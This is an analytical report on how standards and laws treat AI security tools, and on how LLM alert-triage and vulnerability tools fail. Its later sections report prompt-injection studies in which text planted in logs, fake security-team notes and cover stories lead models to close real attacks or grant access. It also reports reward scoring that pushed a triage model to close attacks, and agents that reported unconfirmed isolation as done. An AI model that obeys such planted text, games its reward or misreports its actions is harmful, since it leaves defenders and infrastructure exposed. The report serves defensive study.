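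The Profile is still a draft. NIST published it on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, reported that a fuller public draft would follow in 2026. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists the themes of a January meeting on the draft, including ideas for more specific guidance based on risk and the need for consistent AI terms. NIST held three more working sessions in April and May. In mid-November the project page, now called *Cyber SI Profile*, still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments" and listed no newer draft. The "SI" comes from an executive order of 29 September 2026, which told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

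NIST's AI additions to SP 800-53, the catalogue of controls used in federal authorisations to operate, are at an even earlier stage. Each addition, called an *overlay*, adapts the catalogue to one kind of system. NIST proposes five, covering LLM assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The electricity company's tool would probably fall under the overlay for LLM assistants or the one for single agents.

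NIST had hoped to publish a first draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, but in January it released only an annotated outline, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026). The outline covers the general method (IR 8605) and predictive AI (IR 8605A), so the overlays for LLMs and agents have not yet reached the outline stage. The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed no public draft when NIST updated it on 20 October 2026.

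The overlays may not help much with verdicts, even once NIST finishes them. Their stated focus is the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users. An overlay might require an agency to control who can edit the tool's instructions, but it is unlikely to specify what rate of missed attacks the official who signs the authorisation should accept.

### ETSI's baseline requirements

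CISA and its partners refer operators to three documents from ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and information technology. The main one is TS 104 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, which ETSI has since developed into a European Standard, EN 304 223. Its 13 principles cover an AI system's design, development, deployment, maintenance and disposal. Most of the detailed requirements apply to either the developer (here, the tool's vendor) or the system operator (the electricity company).

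Under these requirements, the vendor has to assess threats specific to AI, such as poisoned training data and prompt injection. It must track and protect its models, data and prompts. The tool should have only the permissions it needs on other systems. After a major update, the vendor should repeat its security testing as if it had developed a new model. The company has to log what the tool and its users do.

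The testing in ETSI's baseline is a security assessment. A tester might plant a command in a login name to see whether the model obeys it, but would not necessarily measure how many ordinary attacks the tool misses. The baseline comes closest to assessing the quality of verdicts when it recommends that operators analyse their logs to check that the model still produces the desired outputs. To do this, the company would need to know what the correct outputs were, and it doesn't know that for alerts nobody has investigated.

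Security testing does protect verdicts in one important case, when an intruder hides commands in alerts. A tool that follows those commands will close the alerts the intruder wants closed, however well it performs on others.

### The EU AI Act's exclusion for cybersecurity

The documents from CISA, NIST and ETSI are voluntary for a private company. The EU AI Act is binding, and it places its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems. One high-risk category covers AI intended as a *safety component* in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The provider of such a system must manage its risks, document it, make it keep logs and design it so that people can oversee it. The system must also be appropriately accurate and robust, and its instructions must state its accuracy. This would help the electricity company, especially if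 the instructions gave the rate of missed attacks separately from overall accuracy.

These duties probably don't apply to a defensive tool. Recital 55 of the Act describes the safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect its physical integrity, or people and property, such as those that monitor water pressure. It adds that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count. The legislators may have wanted to leave such products to cybersecurity law. But the Cyber Resilience Act leaves accuracy to the AI Act, whose accuracy requirement covers only high-risk systems, so neither law sets a specific accuracy requirement for the company's tool.

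The exclusion is less certain for a tool that can disconnect plant equipment. The AI Act's articles define a safety component to include one whose failure endangers health, safety or property. An automatic isolation tool at level 1 could fit that description even though its purpose is cybersecurity. The exclusion is in a recital, which helps courts interpret the law but cannot override its articles, so a regulator could argue either way. The exclusion also applies to components used "solely" for cybersecurity, so a vendor that sold one product to detect both intruders and failing transformers would have a weaker claim to it.

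The duties also do not apply yet. They were due to apply to the listed uses, including critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU product safety law.

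Since August 2025, the Act has required companies that release new general-purpose models to give developers who build on them, such as the tool's vendor, information about the models' capabilities and limitations. That information is general, so it won't include a model's miss rate on a particular company's alerts.

### Secure tools and correct verdicts

| Document | Does it assess the tool's own security? | Does it assess whether the verdicts are right? | Status in December 2026 |
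|---|---|---|---|
| CISA and partners' OT guidance | Yes | Partly: operators should know the error rates, but there is no limit | Final, voluntary |
| Cyber AI Profile, Secure part | Yes | Very little | Preliminary draft, voluntary |
| Cyber AI Profile, Defend part | Partly | Partly: human review, confidence thresholds and comparison with ground truth, but no limit | Preliminary draft, voluntary |
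| SP 800-53 overlays for AI | Yes | Not as planned | Outline of the method and the predictive AI overlay only |
| ETSI baseline | Yes | Very little: operators should check logs for unwanted outputs | Published, voluntary |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Yes | Yes: appropriate accuracy, stated in the instructions | Binding from December 2027 for critical infrastructure, but probably not for tools used solely for cybersecurity |

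A buyer can easily confuse the two kinds of assessment, because a vendor may describe both as evidence that its AI is secure. The tool that closes all 2,000 alerts unread could do very well on the ETSI baseline, because it has no model to steal and ignores its input, so prompt injection has no effect on it. But a check on its missed attacks would quickly show that it is useless.

### GAO's options for policymakers

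In November 2026 GAO proposed 16 policy options for AI in cybersecurity, drawing partly on a meeting of experts from government, industry and academia. The options are non-binding alternatives for lawmakers, agencies, standards bodies and industry. Several address the quality of a tool's judgements more directly than the voluntary documents do. These include validating the output of AI security tools before and during deployment, requiring human authorisation for consequential actions that AI initiates, and keeping a rule-based or manual fallback for critical functions.

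The strictest option is to restrict autonomous and nondeterministic AI in consequential functions until it is certified. Its effect would depend on what counts as consequential. If closing alerts counted, the electricity company would have to stop its tool from closing any until the tool was certified. If only actions that change the network counted, the company could carry on as now, because an analyst already approves every isolation.

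Nobody could grant a meaningful certificate of this kind today. GAO itself reports that there are no widely accepted criteria for evaluating what generative AI can do in attack or defence, and notes on its summary page that AI security tools are difficult to test. A restriction "pending certification" might therefore last for years, unless policymakers also took up options such as expanding AI testing environments.

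Nondeterminism is also an imperfect target for rules, because an LLM with its random choices switched off can still miss attacks. GAO's definition of deterministic AI would exclude such a model, since it doesn't follow strict rules. Certifiers would need to keep to that definition and not accept repeatability alone, because repeatability is much easier to demonstrate than correctness.

### Caution or speed?

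The National Academies and industry groups counter that slow adoption leaves infrastructure exposed. Attacks continue while a tool is being certified, and a utility that bans a useful tool has to defend itself with what it already had.

That alternative can be weak. At half an hour per alert, the electricity company would need 1,000 hours of work a day to investigate all 2,000 alerts fully, or 125 analysts on eight-hour shifts. Very few utilities have that many, so its analysts would skim or ignore most alerts. If they properly investigated half of the alerts, chosen at random, they would miss about ten of the 20 attacks. An LLM that missed four would be a great improvement, even though no safety engineer would accept that failure rate for an emergency shutdown. Analysts who start with the most serious alerts will do better than random choice, so the company has to measure how many attacks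 its own analysts miss before it can compare them with an LLM.

Recent attacks only partly support the case for faster defence. GAO describes a widespread attack in February 2026 by an attacker with little skill who used commercial AI services. The attacker got into several devices with stolen credentials, because the devices had weak passwords and no second login step. Their owners could have prevented this with ordinary precautions, without an LLM. In June, investigators reported that attackers had used AI agents to test malicious code against different security products. This is better evidence for faster defence, because attackers who test their code this way will get past fixed detection rules more often. But if they can buy an LLM triage tool, they could test their code against that too.

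Lack of money may hold some operators back more than regulation does. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends public funding for especially vulnerable groups, including local utilities. A small utility without the staff to investigate its alerts has the most to gain from an LLM but is also the least able to test one.

The case for speed is strongest for work that is easy to undo or that a person checks. If an LLM reports a software flaw that doesn't exist, a maintainer loses some time. The case is weakest for isolating plant equipment, where a fast wrong action can cause the outage the defender wanted to prevent. Acting within seconds also helps less there if the safety equipment is separate and still working. Closing alerts falls between the two, because a mistake does no immediate damage but may stay hidden for weeks.

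The staged approach of CISA and its partners could therefore resolve much of both sides' concern. The company could run the tool on live alerts from the start, without waiting for a certificate, but restrict what it may do alone. The tool could begin closing office alerts once the company had measured how many attacks it missed and how many the analysts missed without it. The plan depends on a trustworthy figure for missed attacks, which the advocates of speed need as much as the certifiers do.

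## How do these tools go wrong, and how often?

A defensive tool built on an LLM can draw the wrong conclusion from accurate evidence. In alert triage, this now seems to be a bigger problem than making things up, the fault LLMs are best known for.

### Why models make things up

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations to two stages of a model's training. In the first, *pretraining*, the model learns to imitate a large collection of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this leads to errors even if every statement in the text is true.

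The proof compares writing true statements with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is true. Anyone can use a model that writes as a judge, by looking up the probability it assigns to a statement and accepting the statement if that probability is above a threshold. If the training text doesn't contain enough information to tell true statements from false ones, the model will judge badly, and it must then write falsehoods as well. For a test with equal numbers of true statements and random false ones, the rule is approximately:

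error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging

The full formula subtracts two terms that are both small when a question has many possible wrong answers and the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text.

The rule matters most for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because the number of facts that appear once is an estimate of how many the model never saw. CVE numbers, which identify publicly known software flaws, are probably similar, because the number doesn't indicate what the flaw is.

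Other errors come from a weak model rather than missing facts. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, correctly counted one.

None of this makes hallucination inevitable, since a model that always answered "I don't know" would never state a falsehood. In the second stage, *post-training*, developers could teach a model to give that answer when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Letting a model search for information helps, but the same scoring still rewards a guess when the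 search finds nothing.

One proposal is for tests to state a penalty for wrong answers. If a correct answer earns one point and the tester wants the model to answer only when it is more than 90% confident, a wrong answer should lose nine points. At exactly 90% confidence, the expected gain and the expected loss are then both 0.9 points.

The same incentive can arise when a developer trains a triage model, where escalating an alert to a person is the equivalent of "I don't know". In an experiment in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, a small model earned 1 point for closing a false alarm and nothing for escalating it. It lost 1 point for closing a real attack and earned 0.5 for escalating one. If the chance of an attack is *p*, closing earns 1 − 2*p* points on average and escalating earns 0.5*p*, so closing earns more whenever *p* is below 40%. This scoring therefore favours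 closing an alert with a 30% chance of being an attack, which few security teams would knowingly do.

Before this training, the model wrongly closed 36% of the alerts from attack types it had not seen. The figure rose in all six runs after training, to between 43% and 86%. According to the study, the scoring is a likely cause, but this has not been proven. In a run that trained on every attack type in the test, the share of alerts wrongly closed fell from 27% to 16%.

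### The forms these errors take

The most basic error these tools make in security work is reporting a vulnerability that doesn't exist. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a talk by the founder of curl, examines an AI-written report of this kind. The report named a function that does not exist. Its evidence was a session in a debugger (a program for inspecting other programs as they run), a crash and the contents of the processor's registers, all made up. A maintainer may have to search the code and try to reproduce the crash before dismissing such a report, which takes far more work than generating it.

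Models can also report flaws that don't exist, even when nobody is trying to deceive them. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong et al., 2026) describes a 2024 study in which models reported vulnerabilities in harmless code. In a 2025 study, models changed their verdicts when researchers renamed the variables, which doesn't change what a program does.

A patch can compile and pass its tests but still leave the flaw in place. Ding and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which models added a check for a missing value without fixing the underlying mistake. In a worse case at curl in November 2026, an AI-written report identified correct code as the flaw, and its suggested change would have introduced the vulnerability it was meant to fix.

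Chatbots easily fabricate references. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each gave a different plausible title, and none had the right title or year. Security analysts rely on similar details, including CVE numbers and *indicators of compromise*, which are addresses, file fingerprints and other traces of known attacks. If the electricity company's tool wrongly attributed a supplier's address to a criminal group, an analyst might block that supplier. Error rates for threat intelligence, the work of collecting and interpreting such indicators, are hard to find.

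Agents can also treat an unconfirmed step as done. Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Adversary*, call this "premature progression". They had LLM agents play the attacker in an isolated test network and divided each exercise into nine or ten steps, each with its own sign of success. For example, an agent got credit for removing its tools only if the folder was gone, not just for issuing the command. Agents failed often, even when they followed a plan written by experts, mostly because of malformed commands, an unstable environment, and trouble keeping track of passwords and what they had already done.

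A defensive agent could make the same mistake. Suppose an analyst at the electricity company approves isolating an office laptop, the command times out, and the agent reports that the laptop is isolated. The analyst moves on to the next alert while the intruder is still connected.

### The flood of false bug reports

Many software projects pay a *bug bounty*, a reward for reporting a real vulnerability. LLMs made it easy to apply for these rewards without finding one. By mid-2025, according to Ding and colleagues, about 20% of the reports to curl's bounty programme were worthless AI output, and only about 5% were valid.

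Stenberg first tried milder remedies, according to LWN, a news site for Linux developers. He made people declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming worked a little better. In January 2026 curl announced the end of the bounty, which closed on 1 February.

The false reports soon all but stopped. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, but that 15% to 16% of them were real vulnerabilities, the same share as before the surge in false reports or slightly more. By October, made-up reports were "practically gone" (Stenberg, *ignore the slop*, 2026), even though all of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI. Better models are a likelier cause than the removal of the reward. Removing it may have helped,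 but it can't be the whole explanation, because maintainers of 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they had seen the same trend.

Even accurate reports are a heavy burden. Curl's maintainers need hours or days to assess each report, and good ones take longer than bad ones. *Daniel's week, October 24, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026) describes about ten new reports a day. It also describes a steep rise in code changes written with AI, not all of them good, which led the project to limit each contributor to two open proposals at a time. In response to the reports, the project moved those of low and medium severity into public view from 26 October so that outsiders could help assess them and fix the flaws. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) calls the new policy part of "a survival strategy".

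### Real vulnerabilities and exaggerated ones

The same models have found many real flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update from May 2026 reports a check of 1,752 findings in open-source software that Claude Mythos Preview had rated high or critical in severity. Independent security firms did most of the checking, which found 90.6% to be valid but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical. One flaw was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. It would have let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website, for example, so that a fake site looked genuine.

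By 2 November, reviewers had confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they had reviewed, or 94.2%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). VulnCheck questions how this rate accounts for the 1,654 findings marked as duplicates and the 419 that Anthropic has withdrawn. The reviewed findings are only about a sixth of the total, and the rate may differ for the rest.

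The results at curl look much worse. On 5 November Anthropic's scanning service sent the project 45 supposed vulnerabilities, 44 of them rated low and one medium. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' initial verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Real vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug, not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong (the backwards report) | 1 |

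The success rate is 11% counting only vulnerabilities and 91% counting any real defect. Most of the scanner's reports therefore described real defects that an attacker could not exploit. The gap is partly specific to curl, because other AI tools had already searched its code thoroughly and its maintainers had recently raised their threshold for calling something a vulnerability. But an earlier scan gave a similar result. In May, Mythos Preview reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, and the maintainers accepted one (Stenberg, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, 2026). Three of the others described limitations that curl's documentation already mentions.

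None of these rates counts the flaws that a model fails to find. On 24 August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security had nothing more to report on curl. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) says that an AI system from the security company AISLE found six more vulnerabilities within days. AISLE has an obvious interest in this claim, but the case does show that a report of no flaws is weak evidence that code is safe.

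There is less evidence about patches. Stenberg reports, without giving a count, that some of the fixes that came with the 45 findings were almost exactly right, but that more often a person had to analyse the report and write the fix. Ding and colleagues' evidence on patches comes mostly from 2023 and 2024, and models have improved a great deal since then.

### What triage models miss

The November 2026 triage study, *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, gives some of the most detailed figures on missed attacks. It simulated a large company's network, modelled on Google's published designs, and planted attacks in it, so the correct verdict on every alert was known in advance. Over a day and a half, conventional software detected 39 of 73 attacks and raised 114 alerts, more than half of which were genuine. An LLM then read each alert and closed those it called benign with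 at least 70% confidence.

| | Without an LLM | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | Gemini 4 | Gemini 4 with tools for investigating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms reaching analysts per day | 32.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 9.3 |
| Alerts about real attacks that the model closed | – | 31 of 59 | 21 of 59 | 18 of 46 |
| Detected attacks left with no alert at all | – | 17 of 39 | 12 of 39 | 9 of 39 |

Without extra tools, the models removed about 90% of the false alarms, which is what companies buy them to do. They also closed between a third and a half of the alerts about real attacks. The number of attacks missed entirely was lower, because some attacks had raised more than one alert.

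At the electricity company, where each attack raises a single alert, a tool with these error rates would miss seven to eleven of the 20 attacks a day. It would leave the analysts about 210 alerts to investigate, enough work for 13 people. Without the tool, more than 60 analysts working through a random half of the alerts would miss about ten attacks. The tool could therefore save a lot of money without making the company much safer. The comparison is rough, because only 1% of the company's alerts are genuine, and a model may behave differently when attacks are that rare.

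In many of these misses, the models had processed the right records but classified them as harmless. Hallucination was not the cause. The models had to list the events that supported each verdict, and they never listed one that was absent from the evidence. On real attacks, 56% to 68% of the events they cited belonged to the attack.

Flash-lite performed worse without the tables that link people to their devices and accounts. The share of all attacks that still reached analysts fell from 30% to 21%, and it let through just as many false alarms. Flash-lite also missed more attacks than Gemini 4, even though its verdicts were more repeatable. It gave identical verdicts when the researcher ran all 169 alerts through it again, while Gemini 4's verdicts could vary between runs.

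### When the attacker writes part of the input

These errors can all happen by accident, but in security, unlike in most other uses of LLMs, an attacker writes part of what the model reads. Besides login names and file names, attackers can plant text in the web addresses they request, which the server logs. They also write phishing emails and can put text in malicious programs for whoever examines them. The model receives all this in the same stream of text as the defender's instructions and has no fully reliable way to tell the two apart.

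The crudest form of prompt injection tells the model to ignore its instructions, and it now rarely works. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested it and three subtler forms on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Each combination of task, injection type and defence was tested on 200 artificial log entries, of which 120 were malicious and contained planted text. An injection succeeded if the model classified a malicious entry as harmless, left the malicious activity out of a summary or played it down, or recommended doing nothing.

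Direct orders never got a malicious entry classified as harmless. With no defence in place, notes falsely attributed to the security team succeeded 68% of the time. Text that imitated the system's own formatting distorted 96% of summaries. The table gives the average success rate across all four forms.

| Defence | Classifying entries | Summarising | Recommending a response | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
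| None | 21% | 38% | 21% | 27% |
| Labelling log text as untrusted data | 8% | 31% | 13% | 17% |
| Labelling, and filtering out suspicious phrases | 11% | 19% | 9% | 13% |
| Labelling, and limiting the model to a few fixed answers | 12% | 16% | 8% | 12% |

The averages make the defences look better than they are, because they include forms of attack that hardly ever work. Against the defence in the last row, an attacker who used the most effective form for each task would still succeed with 33% of classifications, 38% of summaries and 20% of recommendations. Most of the distorted summaries never called the entry benign, so a monitor that looked for that word would have missed them.

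Mistakes can do more harm when an agent can act on what it reads. *LogJack* (2026) planted commands in the cloud logs that LLM agents read when they look for faults. In its "passive" condition, Llama 3.3 70B ran the planted commands 30% of the time, while the other models' rates were close to zero. However, even models that recognised obvious planted commands consistently failed to spot ones disguised as references to a company's internal procedures. Devstral 2 granted new access rights in all five trials of one such attack, and explained that the logs documented the solution.

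Some planted text contains no instructions. *ALIBI* (2026) describes malicious files containing text that presents them as legitimate security components and gives harmless explanations for their suspicious features. The model follows its instructions and reasons coherently but reaches the wrong conclusion. In 2025, attackers had tried a direct order in real malware called Skynet, but the model detected and refused it.

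The triage study tested cover stories written by a second LLM, which played an attacker who could learn from failure. This LLM wrote text for fields that a real intruder would control, such as the stated reason for using a special privilege. It saw only the verdict on each attempt, then tried again.

| | Flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks closed without any planted text | 19 of 46 | 4 of 28 |
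| Share of the rest closed after one attempt | 22% | 17% |
| Share of the rest closed by the final attempt | 56% (eight attempts) | 17% (four attempts) |
| The same, with a rule limiting what the model may close | 30% | 8% |

The successful texts were ordinary excuses, such as a claim that engineers had authorised a program for an urgent repair. Telling the model to treat log text as data doesn't help much against them, because the model can treat an excuse as data and still accept it as evidence. The defence that helped was a rule outside the model, which let the model close an alert only if it was at least 90% confident and conventional software had not already given the alert a very high risk score.

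An intruder at the electricity company could steal an engineer's password and enter "relay maintenance" as the reason for a login. The tool has processed many real alerts with that explanation, nearly all of them harmless. Only a check against the actual maintenance schedule would show that the reason was false.

### What better models have fixed

Models have improved most where they can test their own claims. On CyberGym, a benchmark for finding known vulnerabilities, the best result rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Stenberg notes that AI-written reports now often come with a working demonstration of the problem. If a model describes a curl function that does not exist, trying to make curl crash will soon expose the error.

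The tools have improved less at judging how much something matters. In October Stenberg still found AI bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability and at rating severity, though he said people are bad at it too. In triage, Gemini 4 missed fewer attacks than flash-lite and was harder to fool, but it still missed 12 of 39 when the attacker made no attempt to mislead it. These errors are harder to remove because the deciding fact, such as whether the company had scheduled maintenance, is often missing from what the model reads.

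## What can testing show about a tool's reliability in service?

The electricity company could test its tool to measure how many attacks it misses, and the vendor may already have a score. Such scores suffer from *evaluation fragility*, meaning they can change with details that should not matter, or fail to reflect how the tool performs in real use. Even a perfectly fair test would need a very large number of attacks to show that misses are extremely rare.

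### Scores that change with the wording or the day

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, three of the four change the wording, objects or layout of the first. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variations.

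The gap may be smaller for security alerts. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, which alerts rarely contain. But the usual method of submitting each alert once has the same weakness here, because the tester can't tell an alert the tool always gets right from one it gets right three times in four.

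Results on security tests also depend on how testers present the material. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, gave models the same threat reports as page images and as plain text. The models scored 5 to 10 percentage points higher with the text. The researchers also had to adjust the instructions for some models because the scoring program could not read many of their answers.

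Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, found a larger difference in scores between two sets of runs. They gave LLM agents BOTS v1, a public exercise in which players search a fictional company's records to answer 31 questions about two intrusions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol earned 91.4% of the points in the first set and 78.8% in the second. Two related models, Terra and Luna, fell by 14 and 12.5 percentage points. Each score averages three attempts at every question, so chance is unlikely to explain all three falls.

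Between the two sets, OpenAI had verified the researchers' account, and it may also have changed its own systems. On a separate hacking test, Sol's score rose from 9.4% to 87.2% over the same period, mainly because it had refused most of the tasks the first time. Services with the same model name can therefore behave quite differently. If the electricity company tests a tool through one kind of account and runs it through another, the test results may not apply to the tool in service.

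A spending cap of 80 cents a question would also have lowered the score of GPT-5.5, an older model, from 81.0% of the points to 74.1%.

### Leaked questions, wrong labels and unreliable graders

Splunk, which makes a widely used SIEM, published BOTS v1 in 2017, so models may have been trained on the questions and answers. To check for this, Kassianik and colleagues gave the agents only the questions and removed their tools, including access to the records.

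| Model | Points with all tools | Points from the questions alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.9% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.1% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 50.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.7% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 54.9% |

Three of the models earned at least half of the points without seeing any evidence. Leaked answers are a likelier explanation than general knowledge, though Kassianik and colleagues could not establish how the models knew the answers. General knowledge probably supplied some of them, but it should have helped all six models, and the other three earned less than 20%. The full scores of the three high-scoring models are therefore weak evidence of how well they investigate. The electricity company can largely avoid this problem by testing on its own past alerts, as long as the vendor hasn't trained the model on them.

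A test also needs correct answers to compare against, and datasets of software vulnerabilities often lack them. Researchers commonly build these datasets by finding a change that fixed a known flaw and labelling every function it altered as vulnerable. Programmers often tidy up other code in the same change, so harmless functions get the label too. In *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (2023), Croft, Babar and Kholoosi examined four leading datasets. In those drawn from real code, they found that 20% to 71% of the vulnerability labels were inaccurate.

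Testing a model on cleaner data can sharply lower its score. One model scored 68% on an older dataset, using a measure that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms, but 3% on PrimeVul (2024), a dataset with stricter labelling. Wrong labels explain only part of the fall, because PrimeVul also removed duplicates that had let models succeed by remembering code from training.

One way to find suspect labels is to look at the questions that every model gets wrong. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical exam questions, found 107 that all twelve models missed. In each of the three examples it reproduces, the models all chose the same answer, which differed from the one in the answer key. One of those questions refers to a figure missing from the dataset. No doctor has reviewed the 107, so the models may really be wrong on some of them.

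The company's past alerts have the same weakness, because the test treats its analysts' decisions at the time as correct. If an analyst dismissed a real attack as legitimate activity, the test will mark the tool wrong for escalating it.

Some outputs, such as incident summaries, have no single correct answer, so testers often ask another LLM to grade them. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that adding questions, the usual remedy for a noisy score, helps only up to a point, because a grader may consistently favour one system's answers over another's. More questions average out chance differences in which ones the tester picked, but don't remove the grader's preference. On three of the four question sets in the study, two graders with 30 questions gave more reliable results than one grader could with any number. On the fourth, a single grader needed 153 questions to match them.

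Multiple-choice tests don't need graders, but they can still be biased or scored incorrectly. Experts reviewed and edited every question in CyberSOCEval, but Meta's Llama models drafted most of them, which may favour Llama models that take the test. The scoring program for the malware questions also had a bug, which Microsoft's researchers reported. Deason and colleagues corrected the results in October 2025, a month after publication.

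### Exam knowledge and operational skill

A multiple-choice exam is cheap to run and easy to score. *CyberCertBench* (Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2026) collected questions for professional security certificates from public websites, checked the answers by hand and gave the questions to a range of models. It used 80%, a typical pass mark for such exams, as the standard for a human expert.

| Exam | Questions | Result |
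|---|---|---|
| Cisco, general networking and security | 200 | The top models pass |
| Fortinet, concepts of OT security | 43 | Many top models pass |
| IEC 62443, the industrial security standard | 53 | One model passes, with 81% |
| Fortinet, setting up its own products | 141 | No model passes; the best scores 62.4% |

The models did well on widely taught material and badly on the details of particular standards and products, which suggests that a high score in general IT security doesn't mean a model will do well in a plant. The small number of questions makes the results less certain. On the IEC 62443 exam, 81% means 43 correct answers out of 53, and with one fewer the model would have failed. The questions were also public, so they may have been in the training data, which would have raised the scores. The failures are therefore stronger evidence than the passes. The newest models in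 the study date from 2025, and later ones may do better.

CyberSOCEval is closer to an analyst's work because it supplies evidence to interpret. Each of its 609 malware questions comes with a log of what a malicious program did when run on an isolated Windows machine. Another 588 questions draw on 45 threat reports. A question can have several correct options, and a model must select all of them and no others. The 2025 models got 23% to 34% of the malware questions right, and 43% to 53% of the threat-report questions when they read the reports as images. Random guessing would score below 2% on both. Models that reason at length before answering gained less from doing so than they do in mathematics or programming.

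A model can identify a program as malicious and still pick one wrong option about its behaviour, so those low scores don't mean that the models would misjudge two-thirds of real malware. The malware questions also don't show how often a model would flag a harmless program as malicious, because every program in that test is malicious. Deason and colleagues warn against reading the scores as predictions of performance in production. They recommend using them to compare models, and expect organisations to build tests from their own data. *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)*, from the competing security vendor SentinelOne, objects that the format turns defenders' tasks into exams.

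Threat hunters must search for attacks without a list of answers to choose from. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gave agents a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records that included recorded attacks. A program had shifted the times and changed the names so that the agents could not simply recognise the recordings. Each agent had to write its own database queries and report the exact time of each malicious event. To pass, it had to find at least half of the malicious events in every category of attacker behaviour, such as stealing passwords or moving between machines.

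None of the five models passed. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly reported only 3.8% of malicious events on average and reached the 50% mark in 5 of 13 categories. The other four did not reach it in any. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* reports that in a later round, 11 models made more than 880 attempts and none passed.

On BOTS v1, by contrast, the later Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points. The difference in models and possible leaks may explain some of the gap, but each BOTS v1 question also points the agent to a particular fact. For 23 of the 31 questions, Kassianik and colleagues also supplied the answers to earlier questions. In a real hunt, defenders start without knowing whether there is an intruder.

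The 3.8% figure probably understates how well the models would do in practice, because a single intrusion can leave hundreds of malicious events, and a hunter who finds one can call in colleagues to find the rest. The answer key also comes from detection rules written in Sigma, a common format for sharing them, so the test rewards finding events that conventional software could already flag, although a hunter is mainly valuable for finding what the rules miss.

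Simbian, the security vendor that developed the benchmark, argues that models need additional software around them. SecurityBrief US quotes Simbian as saying that it achieved 95% accuracy in customers' networks with some of these techniques. Simbian sells such software, and accuracy is a poor measure of the software's performance when real attacks are rare.

Like GAO, the National Academies find no widely accepted way to evaluate AI's cyber capabilities. A vendor can therefore publish whichever test score makes its product look best, and a buyer has no standard test to ask for instead. The National Academies also warn that these capabilities are advancing faster than anyone can measure them.

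### The same attack in another log format

A tool can fail in a new network even if the attack stays the same. *ARENA* (Barbieri, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) presents one ransomware attack in three log formats. Each version mixes five malicious events with three unrelated events and three legitimate ones that resemble the attack. The Elastic and Splunk formats keep a program and its network connection in one record, while osquery puts them in separate rows that share an identifying number.

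The main experiment used two simple rule-based agents instead of LLMs so that anyone could reproduce the results exactly. Both agents detected all five malicious events in every format. In osquery, however, the agent that examined each record separately could identify the program responsible for only three of the events, while the agent that joined the rows first identified it for all five.

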